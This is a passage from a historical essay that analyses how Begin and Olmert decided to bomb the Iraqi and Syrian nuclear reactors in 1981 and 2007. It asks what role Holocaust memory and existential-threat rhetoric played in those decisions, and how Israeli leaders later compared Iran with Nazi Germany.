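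Three of Begin's ministers opposed a raid in the early discussions, and their military experience made them hard to overrule. Moshe Dayan, the foreign minister, and Yigael Yadin, the deputy prime minister, had both been chiefs of staff, and Ezer Weizman, the defence minister, had commanded the air force. Dayan resigned in 1979 and Weizman in 1980, both over other disputes, so Begin never had to win them over. Begin then took over the defence ministry himself. Ford thinks this made the decision much simpler to carry through and narrowed the dissent that the cabinet heard.

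Begin was meanwhile appealing privately to the Americans. In *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), written two days after the raid, the United States ambassador, Samuel Lewis, reminded Washington how much warning it had received. On 17 July 1980 Begin had devoted an entire meeting to the reactor while convalescing at home. He asked Lewis to send President Jimmy Carter an emotional personal message, urging him to stop further uranium shipments to Iraq before it was "too late". Lewis then told Washington that it could not rule out an Israeli strike within six months. When he brought back a reassuring answer in August, Begin replied that Israel "does not intend to rely on promises".

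### Ten votes to six

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. At the end of the month the American embassy picked up hints that Israel might use the war as cover for an air strike on the reactor. The next day two aircraft, which turned out to be Iranian, bombed it. They did little damage but frightened away the French and Italian technicians. Lewis came to believe that Israel had planned a strike and had called it off when the Iranians struck first.

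In October the cabinet approved a raid by ten votes to six. An Israel Hayom report, reproduced in the Begin Center Diary's *1981 / 2012; Begin / Netanyahu* (2012), describes Begin's emotional appeal to ministers, in which he invoked the Holocaust and warned that a nuclear-armed Iraq would threaten the existence of the state. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel's raid on Osirak*, he told his military chiefs that he would not be "the man in whose time there will be a second ...".

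According to Mueller, supporters and opponents differed mainly over the political damage a raid would do. The opponents feared that it would wreck the new peace with Egypt, alarm the Arab states and harm relations with France. They also expected it to anger the United States, as The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak* recounts, and it did.

The intelligence chiefs raised a different objection. Yehoshua Saguy, the head of Military Intelligence, thought Iraq would need five to ten years to produce the material for a bomb, which left time to look for another solution. Yet Saguy had publicly urged the Iranians to bomb the reactor when their war with Iraq began. He evidently wanted it destroyed, but not by Israel, or at least not yet. Historians usually count Yitzhak Hofi, the director of the Mossad, among the opponents too. But the journalist Ronen Bergman reports that Hofi told Begin in October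 1980 that only an air strike, not sabotage or assassination, could stop the programme. The two accounts are compatible if Hofi thought that bombing would work but was not worth the consequences.

Begin answered Saguy by relying on the worst-case estimate, that Iraq would have a bomb in one or two years. He and his ally Ariel Sharon also expected less political trouble abroad than their opponents did. Begin had long rejected deterrence, and according to Time's *Attack*, he believed in 1981 that no government in Israel's position could gamble that an enemy with atomic bombs would not use them. This reasoning supports acting on almost any probability of nuclear attack, and it dismisses the deterrence for which David Ben-Gurion had built Dimona.

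American and Israeli experts agreed that an Iraqi bomb would be a grave threat, and the ministers largely shared that view. The opponents' known objections concerned the timing and consequences of a strike. An appeal to the Holocaust addressed what Israel would lose if Iraq got a bomb and used it, so it gave a doubter little reason to change his vote. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995) quotes Sharon as calling the decision perhaps the most difficult that any Israeli government had faced, which suggests that the mention of Auschwitz had not settled the debate.

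### Seven months of delay

Israel did not attack for another seven months. With the technicians gone, the reactor could not start up, and Lewis thought this was why Israel put its plans "on ice". If he was right, Begin was responding to evidence that the danger had become less urgent, even though the enemy was as hateful and the potential loss as great as before.

The Americans used the pause to argue for restraint. On 17 December Lewis told Begin that the United States had no hard evidence that Iraq intended to build a bomb, though it thought the programme exceeded Iraq's apparent needs and was meant to give the government the option of building one. He added that hasty action would set back the prospects for peace. American and Israeli experts agreed about how far Iraq had got and differed only slightly over when it could explode a device. Begin thanked Lewis and said he was still deeply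 worried that diplomacy was failing. Ronald Reagan replaced Carter in January 1981, and neither government resumed the talks. Lewis suspected that this silence had contributed to the raid.

Some of the technicians returned in February. Lewis thought Rafael Eitan, the chief of staff, and Sharon had kept pressing Begin all along. The two arguments he attributed to them do not depend on comparing Saddam with Hitler: diplomacy was getting nowhere, and once the reactor was running, Israel could not bomb it without spreading radioactive fallout.

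Begin set the attack for 10 May 1981 but postponed it at the last moment after a letter from Shimon Peres, the leader of the Labour opposition, whom he had told of the plan in December. Peres wrote that it was his civic duty to advise Begin to give it up. He argued that the dates that worried the government were not realistic, that a step meant to prevent something could become a catalyst for it, and that Israel would find itself alone, like a bush in the desert.

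In a few lines Peres had disputed nearly every part of the case for a strike except the size of the danger. He doubted the deadline, expected serious consequences for Israel and saw that bombing might speed up the programme it was meant to stop. He also had a reason to wait, because France elected François Mitterrand president on the same day and Peres, who knew him well, could hope that he would be stricter with Iraq. Peres had lost family in the Holocaust too, including a grandfather whom the Germans burned alive in a synagogue. He had also done more than anyone except Ben-Gurion to get Israel its own reactor. His opposition is strong evidence that neither Holocaust memory nor a sense of Israel's vulnerability was enough to lead someone to Begin's conclusion.

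The letter delayed the raid by four weeks. It showed Begin that the secret had spread, which gave him reason to postpone the raid but also to carry it out soon. An election was due on 30 June, and Begin did not expect a Labour government to order the attack. He met President Anwar Sadat of Egypt on 4 June, did not mention the plan, and sent the aircraft three days later.

Late that Sunday afternoon Begin summoned his ministers to his home. *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (Kroeger, 1981) describes most of them as incredulous at what they heard. The cabinet had approved a raid in October, so they must have been surprised mainly by the timing. According to The Jerusalem Post's *When Armageddon loomed*, Eitan had told the pilots that Israel might be destroyed if they failed. Eight F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than 90 seconds, and all the aircraft returned.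 The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

### What Begin told different audiences

The government's official statement, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces as *Menachem Begin Administration* (1981), never mentions the Holocaust. The government spoke of a "mortal danger" and said that the reactor was due to start up in early July or early September, after which bombing it would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and harmed tens of thousands of innocent people. It said that the raid took place on a Sunday so that the foreign experts would be off work, and falsely claimed that none of them had been hurt.

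The statement was careless with other evidence too. In it, the government said that Saddam himself had declared, after the Iranian raid, that the reactor was aimed only at Israel. Ford, following Nakdimon, traces a very similar remark to a Baghdad newspaper quoting Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister. Aziz's remark was still a threat, but the government should have known who made it, since it was using its enemy's declared intentions to justify an unprecedented attack.

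Begin spoke very differently in person. At a press conference on 9 June he said that Saddam would have had three, four or five bombs within a few years. "Another Holocaust would have happened in the history of the Jewish people," he said, and then added, "Never again, never again!" Time's *From the Soul* records him asking that week whether his listeners had not heard of the million and a half Jewish children sent to the gas chambers. In a letter to Reagan, he likened the children the Nazis had gassed to Israeli children who, he said, had been about to die of radiation.

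Begin invoked the Holocaust with aides, generals, ministers and presidents, and omitted it only from the formal text that his government addressed to "enlightened public opinion". Had it been only a way to sell the raid, he might have saved it for the public. In a private letter to the South African defence minister, held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Eitan wrote that Israel would not let "these crazy Arabs" have nuclear weapons. He agreed with Begin that Israel could not deter Iraq, but his reason was contempt for Arabs.

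Begin may also have had an electoral motive. The raid came three weeks before the election, and Lewis thought such considerations were "not totally absent". He also suspected that Begin wanted to frighten Syria, which had moved missiles into Lebanon. Begin denied acting for electoral advantage, and the timetable partly supports him. The cabinet had voted on the raid eight months before the election, and losing several pilots could have ended his career.

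The plan was secret, so there was no public debate to narrow before the strike. Afterwards, Labour politicians accused Begin of bombing Iraq to win votes. Begin made Peres's confidential letter public and campaigned on it as proof that Peres would have left the reactor standing. This put Peres on the defensive about a warning he had given privately and in good faith. His point about the catalyst received much less attention than his supposed lack of nerve. Begin's party, the Likud, won the election by a single seat.

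### Authority, timing and a tolerable price

The Holocaust analogy probably explains Begin's persistence. He focused on the reactor years before most of his colleagues were ready to act, refused to consider relying on deterrence, and adopted the most frightening intelligence estimate when the estimates disagreed. A prime minister with a different background might have accepted Saguy's estimate of five to ten years and kept waiting.

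It is much harder to show that the Holocaust analogy won Begin his cabinet majority. Ministers would have had to change their minds because of it, and the best-documented supporters, Sharon and Eitan, argued for the strike on practical grounds. Most of what historians know about the cabinet's discussions comes from participants' recollections and official histories, and people who recall a dramatic meeting tend to remember the speech better than how the votes added up. But two of Begin's most formidable opponents had left the government. Begin was also defence minister, which gave him control over much of what the cabinet heard about defence, so he did not need every minister to agree with him.

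The reactor's start-up date best explains the timing of the strike. That date depended on the engineering, and other people could check it. Lewis was angry about the raid and said he would not defend it, but he understood that American officials shared Israel's assessment that the reactor could start as soon as the remaining fuel arrived. He found Begin's argument about a narrow window credible "once you accept his premise" that an Iraqi capability would become an unacceptable risk within one to three years. Begin accepted that premise because of his horror of a second Holocaust.

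The deadline applied only to bombing the reactor with limited harm, but the government presented it as Israel's last chance to act at all. A running reactor still needs time to produce plutonium, and Iraq would then have had to extract it and build a weapon while French staff and inspectors watched. Begin set aside every other way Israel could have interfered during those years.

The expected foreign reaction also mattered, and the raid's supporters predicted it better than its opponents. The US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted to punish Israel, and Washington suspended deliveries of F-16s. But declassified papers cited in the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* show that the mood softened within a week. Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment", and the aircraft arrived a few months later. The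 United States joined the Security Council's unanimous vote to condemn the raid. Egypt kept the peace treaty despite Sadat's humiliation.

The raid also harmed other countries' interests. According to an American intelligence assessment of 1 July, published in the Jewish Virtual Library's *CIA Analysis of Israeli Destruction of Iraqi Nuclear Reactor* (1981), it had badly damaged Washington's ability to bring Arabs and Israelis to the bargaining table. A government will find a strike easier to justify if it ignores such harm to its ally.

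The cabinet demanded stronger evidence on some questions than on others. The military planning was rigorous. Pilots practised on a full-scale model of the reactor, three of them died in training, and planners considered and rejected a commando raid. The technical intelligence was good enough that American experts broadly agreed with it. Begin accepted a lower standard of evidence for Iraq's intentions, which the size of the potential loss can justify. Peres had asked what Saddam would do after losing his reactor, but the known arguments for the raid concerned fuel, fallout, aircraft and foreign governments. Begin's side seems to have given Peres's question far less attention than the flight route to Baghdad.

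### Did the raid reduce the danger?

Israelis soon came to equate the success of the operation with the success of the policy. In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the United States sent an army to the Gulf. The Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial* reported that Israeli specialists were convinced that without the raid Saddam would by then have had nuclear weapons made from Osirak's plutonium.

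That belief assumes that Iraq could have produced the plutonium there without anyone stopping it. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the damaged reactor in December 1982, said that collecting enough for a bomb would have taken decades. The physicist Anthony Fainberg noted that the site held barely enough enriched fuel for a single weapon and that hundreds of foreign technicians would have noticed its removal. Roger Richter, a former inspector, told the United States Senate that the safeguards were weak and did not cover the most sensitive facilities. The head of the international inspectorate answered that Richter had never inspected Osirak. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (The Independent, 2021) describes American documents that suggest the Europeans building the reactor had already quietly contained the danger. If so, the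 raid removed a smaller risk than Begin believed.

The more damaging argument is that Iraq had no real weapons programme until after the raid. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraqi scientists had until then been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, without a firm order or much political backing. After the raid Saddam authorised a secret programme, and Jafar Dhia Jafar, one of Iraq's leading physicists, came out of detention to help run it. The programme wasted a great deal of effort, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. In October 1981 Saddam told his advisers why he had expected the attack and why he wanted nuclear weapons (*Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors*, 1981, Wilson Center Digital Archive).

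Braut-Hegghammer does not say that the raid achieved nothing. Without a French reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which was harder and slower than the plutonium route. Ford agrees that the raid may have strengthened Iraq's wish for a bomb, but thinks it gave Israel at least five to ten more years. Both findings can be true, because r, the fraction by which a strike reduces the chance of catastrophe, can be positive or negative depending on when it is measured.

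Suppose, using invented figures, that without the raid Iraq had a 5% chance of having a bomb by 1986 and a 30% chance by 1991, and that the raid changed those chances to 1% and 40%. By 1986 the raid would have cut the risk by four-fifths, so r is 0.8. By 1991 it would have raised the risk by a third, so r is about −0.33. An observer in 1986 would therefore praise the raid and one in 1991 would regret it, though both had the facts right.

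Defenders of the raid can reply that delay is valuable in itself because other events may intervene, as they did in Iraq. Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed, and had to admit inspectors, who dismantled his programme. But Begin could not have planned on that, and the same inspectors discovered how much secret work foreign intelligence services had missed. The raid replaced a reactor that French engineers could watch with an effort that nobody outside Iraq properly understood. If Saddam had waited two or three years before invading Kuwait, Peres's letter might now be famous as a warning that Israel ignored.

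The reply also depends on a guess about Saddam's intentions. If he was already determined to build a bomb, the raid delayed him and r was positive, but if he was content to keep the option open, the raid gave him a reason to build one. His 1975 boast supports the first reading. Braut-Hegghammer's account of a half-hearted programme supports the second, and her evidence comes from what Iraqi scientists were actually doing. On balance, r was probably positive for several years and then negative. A leader who sincerely feared annihilation had especially good reason to worry about those later years.

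### From one raid to a doctrine

The statement of June 1981 ended with a promise that Israel would "under no circumstances" allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against it. On 15 June Begin told American television that the attack would be "a precedent for every future government in Israel". This policy became known as the Begin Doctrine, and later prime ministers had to explain their decisions in relation to it.

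Begin's promise applied to any enemy state developing such weapons. His ministers had spent months disputing how likely the enemy was to succeed, what consequences an attack would have and whether it would work, but the promise mentioned none of these questions. Ford sees the doctrine as a form of deterrence, since a rival that expects to lose its reactor may never build one. This works only if the rival gives up, and Ford concludes that other countries responded to Osirak by hardening and dispersing their facilities. In *The Begin Doctrine* (2018), Amos Yadlin, who flew one of the F-16s and later headed Military Intelligence, does not treat the promise as an order. He calls the doctrine unofficial and begins with the arguments against bombing a reactor, including the risks of casualties and a failed mission.

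### Hitler in Beirut

Begin had once warned of annihilation only from weapons of mass destruction. But in June 1982, as Israel was about to invade Lebanon to drive out Yasser Arafat's Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), he said that the alternative to war was Auschwitz or Treblinka. The PLO had rockets and gunmen and had killed Israeli civilians, but it had no air force or prospect of a nuclear bomb, and it could not have destroyed the state.

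Begin went on to compare Arafat with Hitler when critics objected to the civilian deaths. The novelist Amos Oz answered him that month in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, in an article headed "Hitler Is Already Dead, Mr. Prime Minister". Oz wrote that Begin had an urge to revive Hitler and kill him again, each time in the person of a terrorist. He said he shared the pain behind this urge, but thought that a statesman, unlike a poet, could not give in to it. He also thought that no number of dead Arabs would heal the wound.

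Oz disputed the comparison of Arafat with Hitler itself. Opponents of the Osirak raid had never needed to dispute Begin's Holocaust comparison, because they could accept everything he said about the Holocaust and still ask when the reactor would start up. The Arafat comparison raised no similar factual question. Arafat, a guerrilla leader besieged in Beirut, resembled Hitler only in his hostility to the Jewish state, and if that were enough to justify the comparison, it would apply to any armed enemy of Israel.

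Begin was unmoved. In early August, with the Israeli army surrounding West Beirut, he wrote to Reagan that he felt like a leader whose soldiers were facing Berlin, where Hitler and his henchmen were hiding in a bunker among innocent civilians. Two weeks later he defended wars of choice in general in an article in the newspaper Maariv, which Peleg-Uziyahu quotes, making much the same argument as he had in 1946. He wrote that no moral law required a nation to fight only with its back to the sea, and that a nation that waited until then might bring a disaster on itself, "if not a Holocaust".

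## The strike on Syria's reactor, 2007

Twenty-six years after bombing Osirak, Israel bombed a second reactor, al-Kibar, in the desert of north-eastern Syria, but this time did not announce it. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor shortly before one in the morning on 6 September 2007, and the military first confirmed the raid more than ten years later, according to PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* (2018). Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had not campaigned publicly against the reactor, but in private he and his advisers had called it an existential threat from the start. His ministers approved the attack with one abstention.

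### From suspicion to proof

Israeli Military Intelligence noticed an isolated building near the Euphrates in the summer of 2006. By November its director, Amos Yadlin, thought the site was probably nuclear. Meir Dagan, the director of the Mossad, disagreed because he did not believe that Syria had the knowledge to build a reactor or could have hidden one from Israel. Fear of annihilation had not made the Mossad quick to suspect a nuclear programme in Syria. *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman, 2022) reconstructs the dispute from memoirs and interviews. The journalists Amos Harel and Aluf Benn report in BICOM's *Comment and Opinion* that some senior intelligence officials consider the late discovery Israel's worst intelligence failure since the 1973 war.

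Mossad obtained proof in early March 2007, when its agents copied files from the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was in Vienna. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) describes about three dozen colour photographs taken inside the building. They showed North Korean workers and a plutonium reactor of a type that only North Korea had built in the previous 35 years. Olmert asked a small team led by Yaakov Amidror, a former head of research at Military Intelligence, to check the material. The team concluded that the building was a reactor, that it would threaten Israel's existence once complete, and that Israel should destroy it without delay.

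Olmert had already reached the same conclusion. "We knew that whatever happened, that reactor would be destroyed," he later told Somfalvi in an interview in *Olmert*. Wertman, following Olmert's 2018 memoir, gives two reasons. Nobody could predict how the Syrian government would behave with a bomb, and a nuclear-armed Syria would make the Middle East less stable. Neither reason depends on comparing Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to Hitler. In February Olmert had asked the Turkish prime minister to find out whether Assad would open secret peace talks.

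The case against Syria was stronger in one respect than the case against Iraq had been, because Syria had hidden the construction of its reactor, in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the secrecy was evidence that the reactor was meant for weapons. Iraq had bought its reactor openly and accepted inspectors.

### What Olmert told Bush

Olmert wanted the United States to bomb the reactor. In April he sent Dagan to Washington with the photographs, and soon afterwards he telephoned President George W. Bush to ask him to destroy it. He thought Syria would be less likely to retaliate against an American attack, which would also serve as a warning to Iran.

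American intelligence agencies confirmed that the building was a reactor. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told Bush that it was part of a weapons programme and that his analysts could think of no other use for it. But the agencies had found neither a plant for extracting plutonium nor any work on a warhead, so they expressed only "low confidence" that the weapons programme existed. Wertman says that the CIA doubted the Israeli reports about the reactor, but Hayden, as Makovsky quotes him, expressed doubt only about the rest of the programme.

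That doubt mattered to Bush, who had invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. He wrote in his memoir that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies called the project a weapons programme. Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted to bomb the reactor anyway. Three officials who took part in the deliberations later defended Cheney against the charge that he had failed to learn from past intelligence failures. *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, 2011) calls that version of events "revisionist and misleading". Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, proposed demanding immediate inspections and going to the Security Council if Syria refused. According to the Daily Alert summary of an article by Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser, Bush took her side even though the reactor was only a few months from being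 "hot".

Bush telephoned Olmert with this decision on 13 July. In Bush's memoir, Olmert answers, "This is something that hits at the very serious nerves of this country." In his own memoir, Olmert says that Israel "cannot live with a Syrian nuclear reactor", which would change the whole region. *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused*, in The Times of Israel, gives Abrams's blunter version, in which Olmert said that if Bush was not going to act against the reactor, "then we are".

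The three men agree on what Olmert decided but report his words differently. None of these quotations mentions the Holocaust. The remark about nerves may allude to it, but far less directly than Begin's letter to Reagan about gassed children. Olmert's argument against Rice's plan was that Assad would stall until the reactor was running. Abrams also worried that Assad, once he knew he had been caught, might put a kindergarten next to the site.

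Israel and the United States drew opposite conclusions from the same photographs. Holocaust memory could explain the difference, but so could the two countries' circumstances. A Syrian bomb would have threatened neighbouring Israel far more than the United States, and American officials did not want a third war while the country was already fighting two. Cheney also favoured a strike, though he had no such memory to influence him.

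The exchange also shows that Olmert asked for less evidence than Bush did, because he did not insist on finding the plutonium plant, and by 2012 nobody had found one. Israel stood to lose more, which could justify this. But Olmert had still waited for proof that the building was a reactor, and he and the generals spent months considering whether they could destroy it without starting a war.

### Barak's case for waiting

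Ehud Barak, a former prime minister and chief of staff, became defence minister in mid-June. He agreed that the reactor was an existential threat and that Israel had to destroy it, but he wanted to delay the strike to give the army's northern command time to prepare. The 2006 war with the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had gone badly, and Barak feared a worse one with Syria.

Barak also said that neither of the plans he first saw was good enough. One was quiet but might leave the reactor standing, and the other would destroy it but probably start a war. The air force commander, Eliezer Shkedi, partly supports this account. He says in *We can only rely on ourselves*, an interview with Limor (2018), that the air force could have destroyed the reactor almost from the beginning, but only in an "aggressive" way that might well have led to war. By mid-July he had a plan that was both quiet and reliable.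 Barak was still arguing for delay on 1 August, so he must have had other reasons for waiting.

Colleagues suspected that Barak wanted to delay the strike out of ambition. An official inquiry into the 2006 war was due to report around the end of the year and might have forced Olmert out, leaving Barak to order the raid and take the credit. A June poll showed Olmert's party falling from 29 seats to 11 and Barak's rising from 19 to 29. Yadlin believed that ambition explained the delay, but Shkedi found this hard to believe of a man with Barak's record. Shaul Mofaz, another former chief of staff, also supported the delay, which suggests that the military argument for it had some merit.

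The most important disagreement was over whether Israel had to strike before the reactor started up. Israel's atomic energy committee estimated that bombing a running reactor would contaminate the Euphrates and endanger millions of people. Barak replied that a careful attack soon after start-up would not, and that if Israel had discovered the reactor later, it would have bombed it anyway. Olmert conceded that this might be true, but said the world would then have blamed Israel for not acting sooner. On that view, force would still have worked after start-up, but with much greater harm to Syrians and to Israel's reputation.

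At the cabinet meeting on 1 August, a general began to read out the army's recommendation to strike quickly, but Barak ordered him to stop. Olmert took the general's notes and read them aloud himself. A week later, Olmert gave ministers a long review of the arguments on both sides. He admitted a strike might start a war but said the risk was worth taking because the threat was existential. Isaac Herzog, one of the ministers, remembers that meeting as the turning point.

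Olmert used an existential claim to justify accepting the risk of war, the clearest case in 2007 of such a claim serving as a reason to strike. But he also told ministers that the army expected to succeed with little risk of escalation, and that time was running out. It is unclear from Herzog's recollection which of these arguments persuaded anyone. He and the other participants were also speaking more than ten years later, after long arguments over Iran had made "existential threat" a stock phrase in Israeli politics.

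By the last meeting, on 5 September, the secret seemed about to get out, because an American journalist had asked the Israeli embassy about a Syrian reactor. Gabi Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, wanted to attack that night and thought war was unlikely. Ministers voted to strike and left the method and timing to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni. Avi Dichter, the internal security minister, abstained because he thought the full security cabinet should decide those too. Barak voted in favour. He had accepted the claim of existential threat from the beginning, so it cannot explain why he stopped asking for delay, and the risk of a leak is a likelier reason.

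The ministers had therefore argued freely for weeks about how to deal with the reactor, but not about whether it had to be eliminated. Barak's later support for attacking Iran makes it harder to explain his caution in 2007 as a general reluctance to use force.

### The jets over Auschwitz

Olmert is said to have answered a question about the raid by nodding at a photograph of three Israeli F-15s flying over the Auschwitz-Birkenau extermination camp. The story is supposed to show what he was really thinking.

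The flight took place on 4 September 2003. The Polish air force had invited the Israelis to an air show, and Brigadier General Amir Eshel, who led the formation, had urged his commander to accept on condition that they could also fly over the camp. *IAF Jets Fly Over Auschwitz* (O'Sullivan, 2003) reports that Eshel read a statement from his cockpit in which the pilots promised to be "the shield of the Jewish people". The Auschwitz museum's spokesman, quoted in The Forward's *Israeli Fighter Jets Over Auschwitz*, objected that the camp was a cemetery and that a show of military might was no way to commemorate the dead.

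In *The story of Israel Air Force Flight 301* (Shavit, 2013), Eshel says he is driven crazy by the question of why Allied aircraft photographed Auschwitz in 1944 but never bombed it. The photograph implies that an Israeli air force would have intervened.

Shkedi made the picture famous. His father had jumped from a train near Budapest in 1944, and the Germans murdered the rest of his father's family at Auschwitz. When Shkedi retired in April 2008, he gave copies to the prime minister, the defence minister, the heads of the Mossad and the domestic security service, and the generals and air force commanders. He wrote on them, "To remember, not to forget, to rely only on ourselves." The Jerusalem Post found the picture in hundreds of military offices.

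Olmert owned a copy of the inscribed photograph before the raid, although Limor presents the inscription as the lesson Shkedi drew from bombing Syria. The best evidence is *Letter from Prime Minister Ehud Olmert to Elie and Marion Wiesel* (Olmert, 2007), dated 9 July 2007. In it, Olmert told Wiesel, the writer and Auschwitz survivor, and his wife that the photograph, signed by Shkedi, hung in his office. He wrote this four days before Bush refused to bomb the reactor.

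The story of the nod has a much weaker source. Benjamin tells it in a blog post, *Why we must always 'use' the Holocaust*, without naming the journalist or saying where he heard it. He runs a pro-Israel advocacy group, and the story suits his argument that Israelis should invoke the Holocaust. There is a better source for a similar scene in *The Point of No Return*, where the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg (2010) says that Ephraim Sneh, a former deputy defence minister, pointed out the same photograph on his own wall while they were discussing Iran. The nod may have happened, but the evidence for it is too weak to support an account of Olmert's motives.

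Even if it did, Olmert's conduct does not fit the inscription. With the photograph on his wall, he spent about three months trying to get the Americans to bomb the reactor. Shkedi and most of the general staff opposed this and thought Israel should act alone. The picture may therefore reflect a conviction that influenced Shkedi's advice. He told Limor that the raid was part of making sure "that what happened in the past never happens again". But he also ordered his pilots to avoid shooting down Syrian aircraft, because preventing a war was part of the mission, which suggests that he was not thinking only of annihilation.

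A 2013 Haaretz editorial claimed that the air force deliberately blends dread of another Holocaust into its policy, and cited how highly senior officers value the flight. That shows a shared symbol and probably a shared feeling, but not a motive. A picture that hangs in hundreds of offices cannot explain why the people who work in them disagree. Evidence of a motive would be an officer or minister who recommended something different because of that symbol or feeling.

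### Silence as part of the plan

Olmert kept quiet for a military reason. Psychologists who had studied Assad for the army argued that he might not retaliate if Israel did not humiliate him in public. Israeli officials spoke of leaving him a "zone of denial". A speech about a second Holocaust would have raised the risk of the war that ministers feared. When Israeli reporters asked Olmert about the raid the night after it took place, he replied, "I don't know what you are talking about," according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

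The silence is also evidence against an electoral motive. Olmert was deeply unpopular, and by keeping quiet he gave up most of the political benefit of a strike that many Israelis would have cheered. The following April he only hinted at it, saying that, as far as he knew, Syrian nuclear weapons did not threaten Israelis (JTA, *Olmert hints Israel nixed Syrian nukes*, 2008).

There was no public debate to narrow before the strike, because the public did not know about the reactor. Olmert did brief former prime ministers, including Shimon Peres, who had tried to stop the Osirak raid, and Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition. Makovsky records no objection from either. JTA reported that Netanyahu annoyed the government two weeks after the raid by telling a television interviewer that he had known about it from the outset and backed it.

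Once the reactor was gone, Olmert stopped treating Syria as a threat to Israel's existence, as a leader who reasons from evidence should. In October he asked the Turks to approach Assad about peace again, and indirect talks began in February 2008. He later praised Assad's restraint, telling an audience that "Bashar is no dummy", according to Ynet.

When the jihadist group Islamic State captured the area around the site in 2014, Olmert took this as proof that he had been right, according to Macmillan's *Saving the Country*. Nobody is known to have argued in 2007 that jihadists might seize the reactor, so this risk cannot explain the decision, though it does suggest that the danger was larger than ministers realised.

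### Shared belief or a good opportunity?

There are two plausible explanations for why ministers voted almost unanimously for the strike without public rhetoric. They may have believed so firmly that an enemy's bomb meant annihilation that nobody had to persuade them, and the Begin Doctrine, which was established policy by 2007, may have helped. Or the evidence may have been so good, and the expected retaliation so slight, that people with no special fear of annihilation would have voted the same way.

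Invented figures show how much the second explanation could matter. Suppose the raid itself costs 1 and a war with Syria would cost another 20. The expected cost, C, is 11 if the chance of war is one in two, and 2 if it is one in twenty. If the loss, L, is 100 and a strike removes nine-tenths of the risk, that drop in C lowers the strike threshold from about 12% to about 2%. To lower it as much through speeches alone, Olmert would have had to convince ministers that the loss was 550 instead of 100. Shkedi's quiet plan could therefore have strengthened the case for a strike as much as any speech about survival.

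Israel's later conduct also favours this explanation. According to Macmillan's extract, Israel carried out more than 200 strikes in Syria between 2011 and about 2018, on Iranian bases and on weapons bound for Hezbollah, mostly discreetly and without claiming responsibility. Those targets were dangerous but could not have destroyed Israel, so the government is evidently willing to bomb Syria without an existential threat when it expects to get away with it.

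The timing suggests that Olmert himself believed the threat was existential. He told Bush on 19 June that Israel would attack if the United States did not, about a month before Shkedi had a plan that made war unlikely. He may have been bluffing to get Bush to act, but if he meant it, he was prepared to accept a much higher risk of war than the one ministers eventually voted on. The ministers faced an easier choice, but it still carried a risk of war, which Olmert and Barak wrote into the resolution by hand.

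The cabinet minutes from before mid-July could show which of the two explanations fits the other ministers. If most of them were ready to approve the aggressive plan while expecting a war, belief in an existential threat was probably enough. If they held back until Ashkenazi and Yadlin told them that Assad would do nothing, the low expected risk of war decided their votes. It would also help to know whether any minister asked how high that risk would have to be for him to vote no, and what answer he got.

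## The comparison of Iran with Nazi Germany, 1992–2015

In November 2006, ten months before Israel bombed the Syrian reactor, Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, told a meeting of American Jewish organisations in Los Angeles that "it's 1938 and Iran is Germany". He became prime minister again in 2009 and kept making the comparison, at the United Nations, in Washington and at Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial.

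Israel had not always treated Iran as an enemy. Under the Shah, Israel sold Iran arms and bought its oil, and both countries feared Iraq. Ayatollah Khomeini, who took power in the revolution of 1979, wanted Israel to disappear. Yet Israel sold his government weapons during the Iran–Iraq War in the 1980s, as Ağdemir recounts in *The Holocaust, Securitization of Iran and Israel's Iran Policy* (2016). Israeli leaders knew about Khomeini's threats but judged Iraq the greater danger.

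### From Rabin to Ahmadinejad

That judgement changed after an American-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. Yitzhak Rabin, prime minister from 1992 to 1995, said that Iran would have nuclear weapons, and missiles to deliver them, within three to seven years. According to an opinion article hostile to Netanyahu (Common Dreams, 2015), besides fearing Iran, Rabin needed to justify negotiating with the Palestine Liberation Organization and wanted the United States to keep seeing Israel as an irreplaceable ally. One of his advisers later acknowledged that Rabin had exaggerated on purpose, and his Mossad director recalled that Israeli intelligence ranked Iran well below Iraq. If these accounts are right, Rabin was using an existential claim to win support for policies, including a peace process, that he had chosen for other reasons.

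In July 1996, within a month of first becoming prime minister, Netanyahu told the United States Congress that Iran was the most dangerous regime in the Middle East and that a nuclear-armed Iran could be a catastrophe for all mankind. Common Dreams therefore cannot be entirely right in claiming that he accepted a reassuring Mossad briefing on taking office and that his government stopped describing Iran as a threat for six months.

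Iranian leaders then made the comparison with Nazi Germany much easier. In 2001 Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president, said that "the use of even one nuclear bomb inside Israel will destroy everything", but would only harm the Islamic world. In October 2005 the new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said that Israel should be "wiped off the map", in the usual translation. He later called the Holocaust a great deception, and his government invited people who denied it or played it down to a conference in Tehran.

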